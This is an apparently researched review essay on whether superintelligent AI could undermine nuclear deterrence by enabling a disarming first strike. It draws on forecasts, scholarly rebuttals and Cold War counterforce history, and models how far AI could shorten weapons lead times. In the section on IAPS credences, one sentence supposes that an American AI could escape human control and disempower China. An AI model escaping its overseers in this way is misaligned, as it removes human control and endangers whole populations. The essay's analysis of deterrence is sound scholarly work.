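*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, also addresses the speed of change but gives no dates. It argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to adapt. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Superintelligence could produce a jump of that size by automating military research.

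According to the essay, an attacker probably could not destroy every weapon in a first strike, and missile defense probably could not stop a full retaliation, but the two together might plausibly work. As long as the attacker is unsure of success, the defender has time to improve its forces, which keeps the attacker unsure for longer. The defender can repeat this until technological progress slows, but only if its own AI is good enough to keep up.

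On this argument, China would probably keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry. Russia has almost none, so it would eventually fall behind unless a country such as China supplied it with chips and advanced models. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome.

The essay gives a mostly economic account of how Russia would lose and compares this to the fall of the Soviet Union. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one about deterrents, because a state can become poor and politically weak while it is still far too dangerous to disarm. The Soviet Union collapsed with its nuclear arsenal intact, and no other country used the opportunity to attack it.

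### Where the two views part

Both views depend on one country getting far ahead in AI and staying there while it builds its weapons. In both, the attacker would win by deploying huge numbers of new sensors, drones and interceptors before the defender can replace its older forces.

They disagree mainly about whether AI will improve itself fast enough to produce superintelligence within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that it will. Pimpale assumes that progress continues at roughly its recent pace, so his attacker still has much weaker AI in the mid-2030s. They disagree less about how long it takes to build new weapons. In *AI 2027*, the weapons appear 11 to 24 months after superintelligence, while in Pimpale's scenario they take two to five years after a country gains a sufficient lead.

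Someone could therefore accept both the scenario's AI dates and Pimpale's slower construction estimate. If construction takes three to five years, superintelligence in December 2027 would give the attacker its weapons between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032. If superintelligence came in 2030, as it would have in the later scenario without government intervention, the weapons would arrive between 2033 and 2035.

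Superintelligence might build faster than this, especially with robots to do the welding and assembly that Pimpale leaves to people. But an attacker who started earlier would lack things that Pimpale expects to be available by the 2030s. The rockets that would launch satellites for $100 a kilogram are not yet in service, and the United States doesn't plan to launch the first satellite in its new radar network until 2028.

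## The opposing view: retaliatory forces survive advanced AI

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think nuclear forces will probably still be able to retaliate even after AI becomes much better at finding them. They made the case in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode released in March 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*. Neither guest gives a probability or a date of their own. The closest they come is citing Stefanick's 20-year judgment about submarines.

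### Why one good method is not enough

The opposing argument starts from the attacker's need to defeat submarines, missile trucks and silos together. Winter-Levy says the attacker would have to be close to 100% certain of success, while the defender only has to make one part of the plan doubtful.

A few command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy expects advances in AI to make little difference to them, because better information about their location wouldn't help an attacker destroy them.

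Where information does matter, physics limits how much of it an attacker can get. Even the best software can't recover a signal that faded before reaching any sensor. At some point the attacker needs more sensors in the water, and full coverage would mean putting some in contested waters, where the defender could sabotage them.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect the defender to respond, often with simple measures such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's, so in their account a country can be far behind in AI and still keep its deterrent. This is an important disagreement with Pimpale, whose attacker wins by being far ahead in AI.

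How close to perfect a first strike must be depends partly on what the attacker is willing to lose. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favored "damage limitation," on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, finds the second view fairly persuasive and suggests that an attacker able to destroy 295 of 300 missiles might decide differently from one facing all 300.

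If she is right, AI would not have to be nearly as capable, and the danger could come earlier. But a government might try to limit damage in a nuclear war it already thinks unavoidable, yet be unwilling to start one if that meant losing two cities.

### What Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede

Their confidence is weakest in a "fast takeoff," in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in weeks or months. Lalwani says this "could really change the calculus." Winter-Levy suggests comparing how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly the threatened country adapts. If the advantage comes faster, the country is vulnerable for a time. This could happen even with gradual AI progress if the country's government were slow to adapt or failed to notice a rival's progress.

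They consider cyberattack the most plausible route for AI, since flaws in command networks may already exist.

Proponents of this view expect that, even in a fast takeoff, militaries would have to test the new systems and change their plans and organizations, and leaders would have to be willing to use them. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. The precedent is imperfect because the United States had very few bombs in the first years of that monopoly. Slow institutions would also only delay the danger, whereas a physical limit on detection might keep submarines safe indefinitely.

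### Geist's case for the hider

Edward Geist, who wrote the 2018 RAND report with Lohn, extends the argument in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that AI may help a country hide its forces as much as it helps a rival find them, and that some of the rival's problems may be too hard for any computer.

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains the two parts of the case against perfect awareness. One is that the data may be wrong. A report of a missile truck may come from a faulty sensor or a planted decoy, so the attacker needs a theory of which reports to believe. The reports alone can't supply that theory, since any of them might be false. If the theory is mistaken, more data may make the attacker more confident in the wrong answer.

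The other part concerns *computational complexity*, the study of how much computing a problem requires as it grows. Many arrangements of the defender's forces could produce the same sensor readings. Suppose an attacker sees 100 objects, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Another sensor might rule some of them out, but the attacker must also reconcile its readings with those from every other sensor. Geist argues that this work can grow faster than anyone can add computing power, and an attacker can't use an answer that takes centuries to compute.

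Lin admires the book but points out two gaps in this argument. The mathematical result applies to the worst case, and real searches may be much easier. An approximate answer, which often takes far less computation, might also be good enough, depending on the kind of error. An attacker with plenty of warheads to spare could tolerate a plan that wastes some on decoys, but not one that overlooks a submarine.

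The defender, however, can try to create the worst case on purpose. Geist calls AI used this way a "fog of war machine," according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Rehman's essay for the Modern War Institute says such a system might, for example, insert false images into a satellite feed, imitate officers in the nuclear chain of command, or direct underwater drones that sound and move like a missile submarine.

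According to Lin, the defender also has the advantage of knowing its own forces better than the attacker does. It can simulate an attack and test countermeasures, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which ones it will face. But the attacker may have sensors that the defender doesn't know about, and a decoy that copies a truck's shape and heat may not fool a sensor that measures something else. Geist gives good reasons to expect AI to help both sides, but nobody has yet shown which side it would help more.

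### Goldstein and Salib's two possibilities

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the consequences of the race to build advanced AI depend on nuclear deterrence, whereas most forecasts treat nuclear weapons as one of the things the race might affect. The winner of the race will not rule the world if AI leaves deterrence intact, according to the paper. If AI does threaten deterrence, the paper argues, the result is extremely dangerous whoever wins, because countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

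Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, say they are still unsure which possibility is right. Their argument relies on the simplicity of the weapons. The first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment, and long-range missiles can work with 1950s technology. A hacker can't break into a warhead that isn't connected to a network, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake in these debates is underrating AI, and the next most common is assuming that a sufficiently advanced AI could do anything.

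Even if deterrence holds, the country with the best AI gains a good deal. The United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so a China with much better AI might win there while American territory stayed safe. The leading country might also start more wars through allies and proxies, as long as it did not directly attack another nuclear power.

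In the other case, frightened governments might let more officers order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the order. A weak state might even threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping that fear of nuclear winter would deter an attacker with perfect missile defenses. These measures would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

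Horowitz (2026) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries are less likely to put AI into nuclear systems in dangerous ways when they are more confident that their forces can retaliate. Exaggerated claims about AI could therefore do harm by weakening that confidence, even if every submarine remained hidden.

### What the IAPS credences measure

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives probabilities, but for a different question. The paper assesses "mutual assured AI malfunction," the idea that countries will sabotage a rival's AI projects before the rival can build superintelligence.

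| Claim | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three are true | About 25% |

Delaney lists nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt the claim about China's expectations. In this argument, even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon before a rival noticed. Tiny drones might use small explosions to jam missile launchers, as Aschenbrenner's infiltrating drones might, but they would probably miss some launchers and leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Delaney doesn't endorse every reason he lists, so this may not be his own view.

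The 70% should not be read as the chance that China loses its deterrent, or the remaining 30% as the chance that the deterrent survives. China could wrongly expect to be disempowered. An American AI that escaped human control could also disempower China while China's missiles still worked.

### "Impossible" and "not by 2030"

People who expect deterrence to survive differ widely in how strong a claim they make. The political scientist James Fearon makes one of the stronger claims in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He writes that AI is "not likely" to give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike. In his conclusion, he says without qualification that AI will not overturn the nuclear revolution, by which he means the protection that nuclear weapons give even a weak state against conquest. His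 reasoning better supports the more cautious wording, since much of it concerns how many uncertain steps would have to go right for the attacker.

| Who | What they expect | Over what period |
|---|---|---|
| Geist | The search for every weapon may be too hard for any computer | No time limit |
| Fearon | A reliable disarming strike is unlikely | Does not depend much on when advanced AI arrives |
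| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | A disarming strike is extremely hard, but a fast takeoff could change this | No date |
| Stefanick | Missile submarines remain reliable | 20 years and beyond |
| Goldstein and Salib | Unsure | They call the question crucial for planning in the two to five years after March 2025 |

Of these writers, Geist comes closest to saying that a disarming strike is impossible. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't know whether he would go that far. Geist's argument is mainly about finding the weapons, and it doesn't rule out an attack that stops them from being used.

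None of them argues specifically that retaliation will still be possible in 2030. Stefanick's view implies it for any country with missile submarines safely at sea. Pimpale's estimates also imply it, because they put the earliest date for a disarming strike at about 2035, although he thinks one could well become feasible after that. The 2030 claim is much easier to defend than Geist's, since the several years an attacker needs to build and test its systems could be enough to make it true. Someone could reject every argument about computational limits and still think a disarming strike in 2030 is very unlikely.

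### The reply from unknown technology

The most serious reply to this view, as with *AI 2027*, is that superintelligence might find a method nobody has considered. Analysts who expect deterrence to survive mostly reason from today's technology. When Rodriguez asked how AI might find submarines, Winter-Levy himself mentioned this possibility, then set it aside to discuss improvements on what countries already do.

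Showing that each known route is difficult doesn't rule out others. Seawater blocks radar, for example, but it doesn't protect a submarine from sabotage during maintenance. An unknown method would also weaken the argument that defenders adapt, since a navy can't conceal a signal it doesn't know its submarines give off.

Fearon compares this kind of reasoning to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they play. If AI can hack any command network, the defender can disconnect its network from the outside world, but then someone can suppose that AI can brainwash the people who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would still be among our five biggest problems. He argues that if AI can do anything, no policy can protect against it. That is a good reason not to plan around unlimited AI, but it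 isn't evidence that a more ordinary surprise won't happen.

The limits he proposes are more helpful. No AI can break the laws of physics or know the result of a coin flipped in private. A captain who chose a patrol route by coin flips would defeat an attacker that relied on predicting the submarine's position. The coin flips wouldn't help against an attacker that could detect the submarine directly, but detection requires a physical signal and a sensor to receive it.

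Proponents could therefore make the reply testable by naming the signal, so that physicists could estimate its strength at a given distance and compare it with the background noise. Rehman's Modern War Institute essay says a superintelligence might use methods such as detecting tiny temperature changes in the sea, wakes, and neutrinos from missile exhausts. The neutrino method fails because neutrinos come from nuclear reactions, and burning rocket fuel is a chemical reaction. Testing the other two would require measurements at sea.

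A navy could test the claim that AI can find submarines just by analyzing existing data better. It could give the AI old sensor recordings from waters where its own submarines were patrolling, ask for their positions, and count the misses and false alarms. If the AI located the submarines reliably, that would be a serious warning, though the navy would almost certainly keep the result secret. A rival's submarines might be noisier, so they wouldn't necessarily be safe even if the AI failed the test.

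Nobody can directly test a method that hasn't been invented, but proponents could say in advance how soon after superintelligence they expect a new kind of sensor to work in a laboratory, and how soon after that at sea. They could also look at fields where researchers publish their results, such as medical imaging and geology. If AI repeatedly produced instruments there within months that specialists had thought impossible, Fearon and Winter-Levy would have good reason to be less confident. If several years of superintelligence produced no such instruments, it would be hard to keep predicting that an unknown weapon would disarm a nuclear power soon after superintelligence arrived.

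## The view that counterforce was already gaining, and how earlier predictions fared

Geist, Winter-Levy and Lalwani start from the view that nuclear forces are very hard to destroy today, and ask how much AI could change that. But some scholars think retaliatory forces were never as safe as Cold War theory assumed, and that ordinary progress in sensors and missile guidance has since made them more vulnerable. If they are right, a disarming strike would require smaller advances in AI, and an early date for one is more plausible.

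But analysts have predicted the end of secure retaliation before, and enough time has passed to check those predictions. In the late 1970s, analysts thought American missiles would soon become vulnerable, and in 2006 others thought the same of Russia's and China's.

### Forces less safe than they looked

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) argue that the United States built up substantial intelligence on submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and could track and target them more successfully than most outsiders realized. They consider the long-standing consensus among analysts that an attacker will struggle to find these forces seriously exaggerated.

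This is a claim about tracking, not about whether the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. Lieber and Press, who share much of Long and Green's outlook, wrote in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that neither superpower could have carried out a truly effective counterforce strike from the mid-1960s through the later Cold War. Both claims can be true, because the American navy might have known where many Soviet submarines were on a particular day and still been unable to destroy all of them along with more than a thousand silos.

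Blair and Chen (2006) argue in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* that neither superpower had much confidence that it could retaliate after a massive attack, mainly because the attack might destroy its command system. Both therefore prepared to launch on warning or to strike first. On this account, "assured destruction" described the theory of deterrence better than the war plans.

According to Blair and Chen, American planners' instructions required them to destroy 70% to 90% of Soviet targets in each of four categories, including nuclear forces. As late as 1991, the plan aimed 69 warheads at a single radar north of Moscow. But the planners considered destroying every target unrealistic, and they expected that enough Soviet weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage.

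Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology has since moved in the attacker's favor. In a talk on the same work, Lieber said that better accuracy had undercut hardening and a revolution in remote sensing had undercut concealment. They estimate that the chance of one submarine warhead destroying a hardened silo rose from 9% in 1985 to 80% in 2017. At those rates, an attacker aiming two warheads at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 silos intact in 1985 and about eight in 2017, assuming each warhead succeeded or failed independently.

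The evidence on concealment is weaker. Engineers can measure how far a test warhead lands from its target, but nobody outside government knows what share of Russia's missile trucks the United States could find on a typical day. Still, if Lieber and Press are right, silos are a smaller problem than the submarines and trucks that some forecasts rely on AI to defeat, provided the missiles in the silos have not been launched before the warheads arrive.

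### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s an influential group of American experts, many of them connected with the Committee on the Present Danger, warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles. The Soviets were replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried up to ten warheads, each aimed at a separate target. A common estimate was that the Soviets could destroy about 90% of America's silo-based missiles with as few as 210 of their own 1,400 missiles.

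Those who warned of a "window of vulnerability" expected it to open in the early 1980s, when more accurate Soviet missiles arrived, and to close in the middle or late 1980s, when the United States had new missiles of its own. *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, a September 1981 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Henry Kissinger expected five to seven dangerous years.

Even its proponents did not predict a splendid first strike. American submarines and bombers would have survived, and they could have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy without the silo-based missiles. Proponents worried that a president left with weapons suited only to attacking cities might not dare to use them, since the Soviets would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. They feared that Moscow could then exploit the imbalance in a crisis without firing anything.

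Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the forecast against Soviet documents that Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry, had kept. Much depended on accuracy, which analysts express as *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of the circle around a target within which half the warheads land. The standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

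P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy it. Squaring the ratio makes the answer very sensitive to small mistakes. A warhead with a 60% chance at a CEP of 250 meters has only a 30% chance at 400 meters. With two warheads per silo, the chance drops from 84% to 51%.

American intelligence made mistakes of about this size:

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
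|---|---|---|
| CEP of the first Soviet missiles with independently aimed warheads | 470 m, later revised to about 400 m | 650 to 700 m |
| CEP of the upgraded versions, tested from 1977 | 220 to 280 m | 350 to 430 m |
| Pressure that Soviet silos could withstand, in pounds per square inch | 5,000, and in some estimates 15,000 to 25,000 | 1,500 at most, and 150 or less for about 40% of silos |

The revision in the first row followed a challenge from Team B, a panel formed in 1976 to offer an alternative reading of the intelligence. The original estimate had already overrated the Soviet missiles, and the revised one overrated them even more.

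In 1981 American intelligence reported that two Soviet warheads had a 75% to 80% chance of destroying an American silo. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that level in 1991, the year it collapsed. The recorded flight tests covered about 6,300 kilometers, while a real attack would have had to cover 8,000 to 9,000, so accuracy in a war might have been different. But missiles usually become less accurate over longer distances, so this difference is unlikely to mean that the American estimates were right.

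American intelligence also misread the purpose of the Soviet program. Podvig finds that its main aim was to secure retaliation. The Soviets spent heavily on missiles that could launch after a nearby nuclear explosion, trucks and trains that could carry missiles away from known sites, and radars and satellites to warn of an attack. In the late 1970s they were developing a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate, but they didn't deploy it on any missile of that period. Former Soviet officials later gave a similar account. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, a Soviet Defense Ministry study had found in 1968 that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

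So there had never been a window for the American response to close. But the scare did help bring about two much more accurate American missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident II, and the Trident II later became a genuine threat to Russian silos.

### Transparent oceans

During the same period, some Western analysts worried that a new kind of sensor, satellite radar, would find submerged submarines. Seasat, an American research satellite launched in 1978, carried a radar that could detect ship wakes and the surface traces of waves deep underwater, and later satellites might detect submarines in the same way. The worry implied that submarines would become vulnerable within the next generation or two of satellites, which would have meant the late 1980s or the 1990s.

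No country is publicly known to have gained this ability over the areas where submarines patrol. Meanwhile, the United States was following some Soviet submarines by older methods, listening with hydrophones on the seabed and sending attack submarines to trail them. If Long and Green are right about how well this worked, the greater danger was to Soviet submarines from these older methods, while outsiders in the 1980s worried about a different sensor and another country's submarines.

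Tracking particular submarines is much easier than making an ocean transparent. The United States could concentrate on the few Soviet boats at sea. Blair and Chen say the Soviet navy normally kept only 15% to 25% of its missile submarines on patrol and planned to send out the rest in a crisis. An American navy that could follow every boat on patrol in an ordinary month might have lost track of many in a crisis.

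Hunting Russia's missile submarines became easier after the Soviet collapse mainly because far fewer were at sea; the technology for finding them had changed much less. The submarines made 60 patrols in 1990 and about two a year after 2000. In 1998, Russian military leaders said publicly that they doubted their submarines could evade American detection. Blair and Chen accept that the United States might be able to sink a lone Russian submarine, but they found little public evidence of recent advances in trailing and note that this would have been possible ten years earlier. A forecast based only on sensors would have missed the drop in patrols, and a forecast about AI that assumes patrols will continue at today's rate would miss any similar change.

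### The 2006 claim of American primacy

Lieber and Press (2006) made the boldest of these predictions in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. They thought it could already do this to China and should be able to for at least another decade.

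They relied on two trends. American weapons had improved, above all through the Trident II, while Russia's forces had shrunk and decayed. Russia had 58% fewer intercontinental missiles and 80% fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days, and most of the remaining submarines stayed in port. Its warning radar coverage had a large gap facing the Pacific. China had only 18 intercontinental missiles, all in fixed positions. They were kept unfueled, with their warheads in storage, and fueling them would have taken about two hours.

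Lieber and Press tested the idea for Russia with a computer model. They assigned the most accurate American weapons to the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving weapons to the Russian forces that could react fastest. They also aimed at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile at each Russian weapon system, because they expected Russia to have little or no warning of either. The model then applied standard unclassified formulas for accuracy and reliability.

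In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. That chance remained good if American weapons were 20% less accurate than assumed, if they were only 70% reliable, or if Russian silos were 50% harder. Lieber and Press tested each change separately, but a real attack could face several of these problems at once. They said clearly that the model did not guarantee success in a real war.

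The result also depended on surprise. In the model, the strike on Russia came on a normal peacetime day, with its submarines in port and nearly all of its missile trucks in their garrisons. Lieber and Press (2006) conceded in *The End of MAD?*, their fuller academic article, that a strike on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. They thought a strike on China could succeed even during an alert. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), the political scientist Jeffrey Lantis quotes their concession about Russia and complains that the model leaves little room for leaders' decisions.

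### The replies

The American government objected mostly to what the article said about American intentions. In Flory, Payne and colleagues (2006), *Nuclear Exchange*, Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, denied that the United States was seeking a first-strike capability and cited its large cuts in nuclear weapons. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, argued that the country had given up any such ambition decades earlier. Neither point shows that the United States lacked the capability. Podvig (2006), in *Nuclear primacy again*, thought Lieber and Press had answered both men convincingly, although he also criticized them.

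Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, said that Lieber and Press had relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces. He began with their statistics on how far those forces had declined since Soviet times. Those statistics prove less than they seem to, because a country that scraps half its silos gives an attacker fewer targets without making its missile trucks and submarines any easier to find.

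Blair and Chen examined Lieber and Press's model in the most detail. They accepted its data on the number, range and explosive power of the weapons but thought its accuracy figures were optimistic. Public estimates of missile accuracy varied by 30% or more, and missiles could be even less accurate in war, so the true error might be 40% to 50% larger than Lieber and Press assumed. The formula above gives each warhead a lower chance of destroying a silo when the error is larger. The table starts from a 90% chance that one warhead destroys a silo and assumes the attacker uses two per silo.

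| Size of the CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos that survive, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 90% | 1 |
| 20% larger | 80% | 4 |
| 50% larger | 64% | 13 |

An attacker with spare warheads could aim more of them at each silo, so this objection alone does not show that Russia's deterrent would survive. The objections about surprise are harder to answer. American bombers were unarmed in peacetime, and Blair and Chen estimated that the first bombers would need at least 12 hours to get ready and most of the force would need about 72. Tankers, crews and submarines would also have to prepare. The model assumed that Russia would notice none of these preparations, even in a crisis, when it would be watching most closely.

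The model's treatment of mobile missiles was another weak point. It assumed that all 291 of Russia's truck-mounted SS-25s were in garrison, or that American satellites could see the nine or so that were not. Blair and Chen's sources, who had access to intelligence, told them that at least one regiment of nine missiles was typically in the field, often two, and occasionally three. Each missile carried a single 800-kiloton warhead, so if the satellites missed one regiment, Russia could still have destroyed several American cities.

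Blair and Chen were less reassuring about launch on warning. They agreed that Trident missiles fired from nearby could probably reach Russian silos before Russia could launch, and that this had been true since the early 1990s. But the margin was a few seconds to a few minutes, which no cautious planner would rely on. Overall, they thought a handful to some tens of Russian mobile weapons would survive.

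They conceded that a rapid attack on Russia's command system, which the model omitted, might have left Russia with no usable weapons at all. Winter-Levy and Lalwani now consider this the most plausible route for AI. A leading critic of the primacy claim already took it more seriously than any other route in 2006, long before anyone proposed using AI for it.

Blair and Chen also proposed a historical test. Russia's patrols, warning system and silos were in a terrible state in the early 1990s, so if it was defenseless in 2006, it had been defenseless for over a decade. In that time nobody attacked it, no new arms race began, and neither Russia nor China adopted a more dangerous posture. This is good evidence against the political consequences that Lieber and Press expected, but much weaker evidence on whether an American strike would have worked, since none was attempted.

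### What Russia and China built afterwards

The people who took part in the 2006 debate also made predictions about the future size of these forces. Several now have an answer.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Russia might have as few as 150 intercontinental missiles by 2010 (outside experts, cited by Lieber and Press) | It still had around 300 |
| Russia would have no new missile submarine before 2008, and probably none until later (Lieber and Press) | Correct: the first joined the fleet in 2013 |
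| China had little chance of a survivable deterrent within ten years (Lieber and Press) | Doubtful: truck-mounted missiles that could reach the United States entered service by about 2007 |
| Neither Russia nor China was likely to take significant countermeasures (Tom Sauer, a Belgian political scientist) | Wrong for China, though it took more than a decade to become obvious |

Russia did modernize. A new truck-mounted missile, the Topol-M, entered service in 2006, the year the article came out, and new submarines and warning radars followed. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen 2025) describes modernization programs still under way nearly twenty years later.

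Alexei Arbatov, a Russian defense analyst, told American diplomats in 2006 that trying to intimidate Russia through nuclear primacy would lead it to invest more in its arsenal, according to a leaked embassy cable, WikiLeaks' *06MOSCOW3333* (2006). He added that the idea of American nuclear blackmail resonated strongly in Moscow, especially in the Defense Ministry. WPS's *A Nuclear Storm in a Teacup*, a Russian commentary, argued that Russia should thank Lieber and Press.

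Their warning was at most part of the reason Russia modernized and averted the outcome they predicted. More than 80% of Russia's silo-based missiles had already outlived their original service lives, so it would have needed new ones anyway, and development of the Topol-M had begun in 1989. Russia probably modernized partly because it feared American counterforce, partly because its old weapons were wearing out, and partly because it could afford to.

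China's buildup came later and was much larger. Sauer put its arsenal in 2006 at 80 to 130 weapons, of which only about 30 could reach another continent. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, put it at about 350 deliverable warheads, rising to roughly 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. China has also dug around 300 new missile silos, which satellite images first revealed in 2021.

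China's small force had been exposed for four decades, and its leaders seem to have accepted this because they doubted that anyone could turn nuclear superiority into real pressure. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), which reviews Lieber and Press's later book, points out that competitive pressures don't affect all nuclear states equally. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a country will respond as soon as an outside analyst declares it vulnerable.

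### How much of this carries over to AI

Earlier predictions that deterrents would become vulnerable are too few, and their results too mixed, to show that the ones about AI will fail. The window of vulnerability prediction was wrong because American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the transparent ocean prediction because the expected sensor never worked well enough. The primacy claim may have been close to right about a surprise attack in peacetime, but it became less accurate as both targets rebuilt their forces.

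Officials with access to secret intelligence were badly wrong about Soviet missiles, and skeptics without it were closer to the truth. But if Long and Green are right, outsiders also underestimated what the American navy and intelligence agencies could do against Soviet forces. Governments tend to assume the worst about a rival's weapons and to hide their own most advanced capabilities, which may explain both errors. This is a reason to doubt official warnings about what a rival's AI can do, and not to treat public silence about a tracking breakthrough as proof that none has happened.

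Defenders have historically had plenty of time to respond. The Soviet Union took eight years, from 1977 to 1985, to develop its truck-mounted Topol missile and start deploying it. China had been developing mobile intercontinental missiles since the mid-1980s and still had not deployed them when Lieber and Press wrote in 2006. These slow responses were good enough because American accuracy also took decades to improve. If AI let an attacker field a new generation of sensors every two years, the attacker could field four generations in the eight years a rival might take to develop and start deploying one missile.

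AI could also help the attacker recover from a countermeasure. If a defender had introduced a new decoy truck in the 1980s, the attacker might have needed years to learn to recognize it. An AI system with enough images of the decoy might learn to in days. Faster recovery weakens the argument from history more than a faster first advance would, because many past countermeasures worked by setting the attacker back for a long time. AI might speed up the defender's responses too, but a country far behind in AI couldn't count on that.

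Some earlier predictions failed for reasons that have little to do with the speed of analysis. American analysts spent years studying Soviet missile tests and still misjudged the missiles' accuracy, and they could not have checked their estimate without Soviet records. An AI that processed the same data faster might have reached the same wrong answer sooner. The analysts also had no way to know how the Soviet force would behave in a crisis, and Lieber and Press's model had the same problem.

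The quickest responses don't require new weapons. In 2006, Russia could have spoiled the attack that Lieber and Press modeled by sending its submarines to sea and its missile trucks into the forest, as it had planned for decades to do in a crisis. A faster attacker would have to find those weapons after they had left, or strike before Russia saw a reason to move them.

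## How far superhuman AI could shorten development, production and testing

An attacker that knew how to design every weapon in these forecasts would still have to build and test them. The forecasters' first disagreement is about *lead time*, the time from the decision to build a system to having it working in the field in the numbers required.

### Seven steps, and what each one waits for

The table divides an imaginary ten-year program into steps. The durations are invented, but the right-hand column applies to most real programs.

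| Step | Years | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | Mostly thinking |
| Design | 2 | Almost entirely thinking |
| Prototype trials | 1.5 | Building the prototypes, then test ranges, weather and sea conditions |
| Factory construction | 1.5 | Concrete, machine tools, electricity supply |
| Production | 1.5 | Materials, suppliers' parts, machine hours |
| Deployment | 0.5 | Rocket launches, ships, trained crews |
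| Validation against real targets | 1 | When and how the adversary moves its forces |

Thinking and waiting overlap in practice. Some research can't continue until someone takes a measurement at sea, and a factory needs engineers to work out why its welds keep cracking. But faster analysis can't shorten every wait. Sound travels differently through warm and cold water, so a team that has tested its sonar only in July doesn't know how it will perform in January, however quickly a computer analyzes the July recordings.

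The attacker has less control over how long validation takes than over development or production. It would need about 300 independent trials in a row without a miss to be 95% confident that its system finds at least 99% of the submarines it looks for. If each trial is a different enemy patrol, that would have taken five years at the Soviet navy's 1990 rate of 60 patrols a year, and 150 years at Russia's rate of about two a year after 2000. The attacker could run many trials at once against its own submarines, but they don't sound or behave like the enemy's. It might also accept less certainty, particularly against a navy that keeps only one or two boats at sea.

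### The formula

If a program takes *T* years and AI makes a share *f* of that time run *s* times faster, the new length is

T′ = T[(1 − f) + f/s]

Computer scientists use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster software runs when only part of it is sped up. In the imaginary program, research and design take four of the ten years, so *f* is 0.4. If AI does that work 100 times faster, the program takes 10 × (0.6 + 0.004) years, or about six years. Research and design then take only about two weeks, so even infinitely fast AI would save only two weeks more.

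If the remaining steps run three times faster, they take two years instead of six, and the whole program takes about two years.

| Speed of the remaining steps | f = 0.2 | f = 0.4 | f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 8.0 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years |
| Twice as fast | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Three times as fast | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Seven times as fast | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The formula also shows how much faster the physical steps would have to run to meet a given timeline. Finishing the imaginary program in the 11 to 24 months that AI 2027 allows after superintelligence would require them to run three to seven times faster than now. Finishing it in Pimpale's three to five years would require them to run only 1.2 to two times faster. Two people who agree that superintelligence thinks a million times faster than an engineer could therefore still disagree by several years about when it could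 disarm a country, because they expect different speedups in the physical steps.

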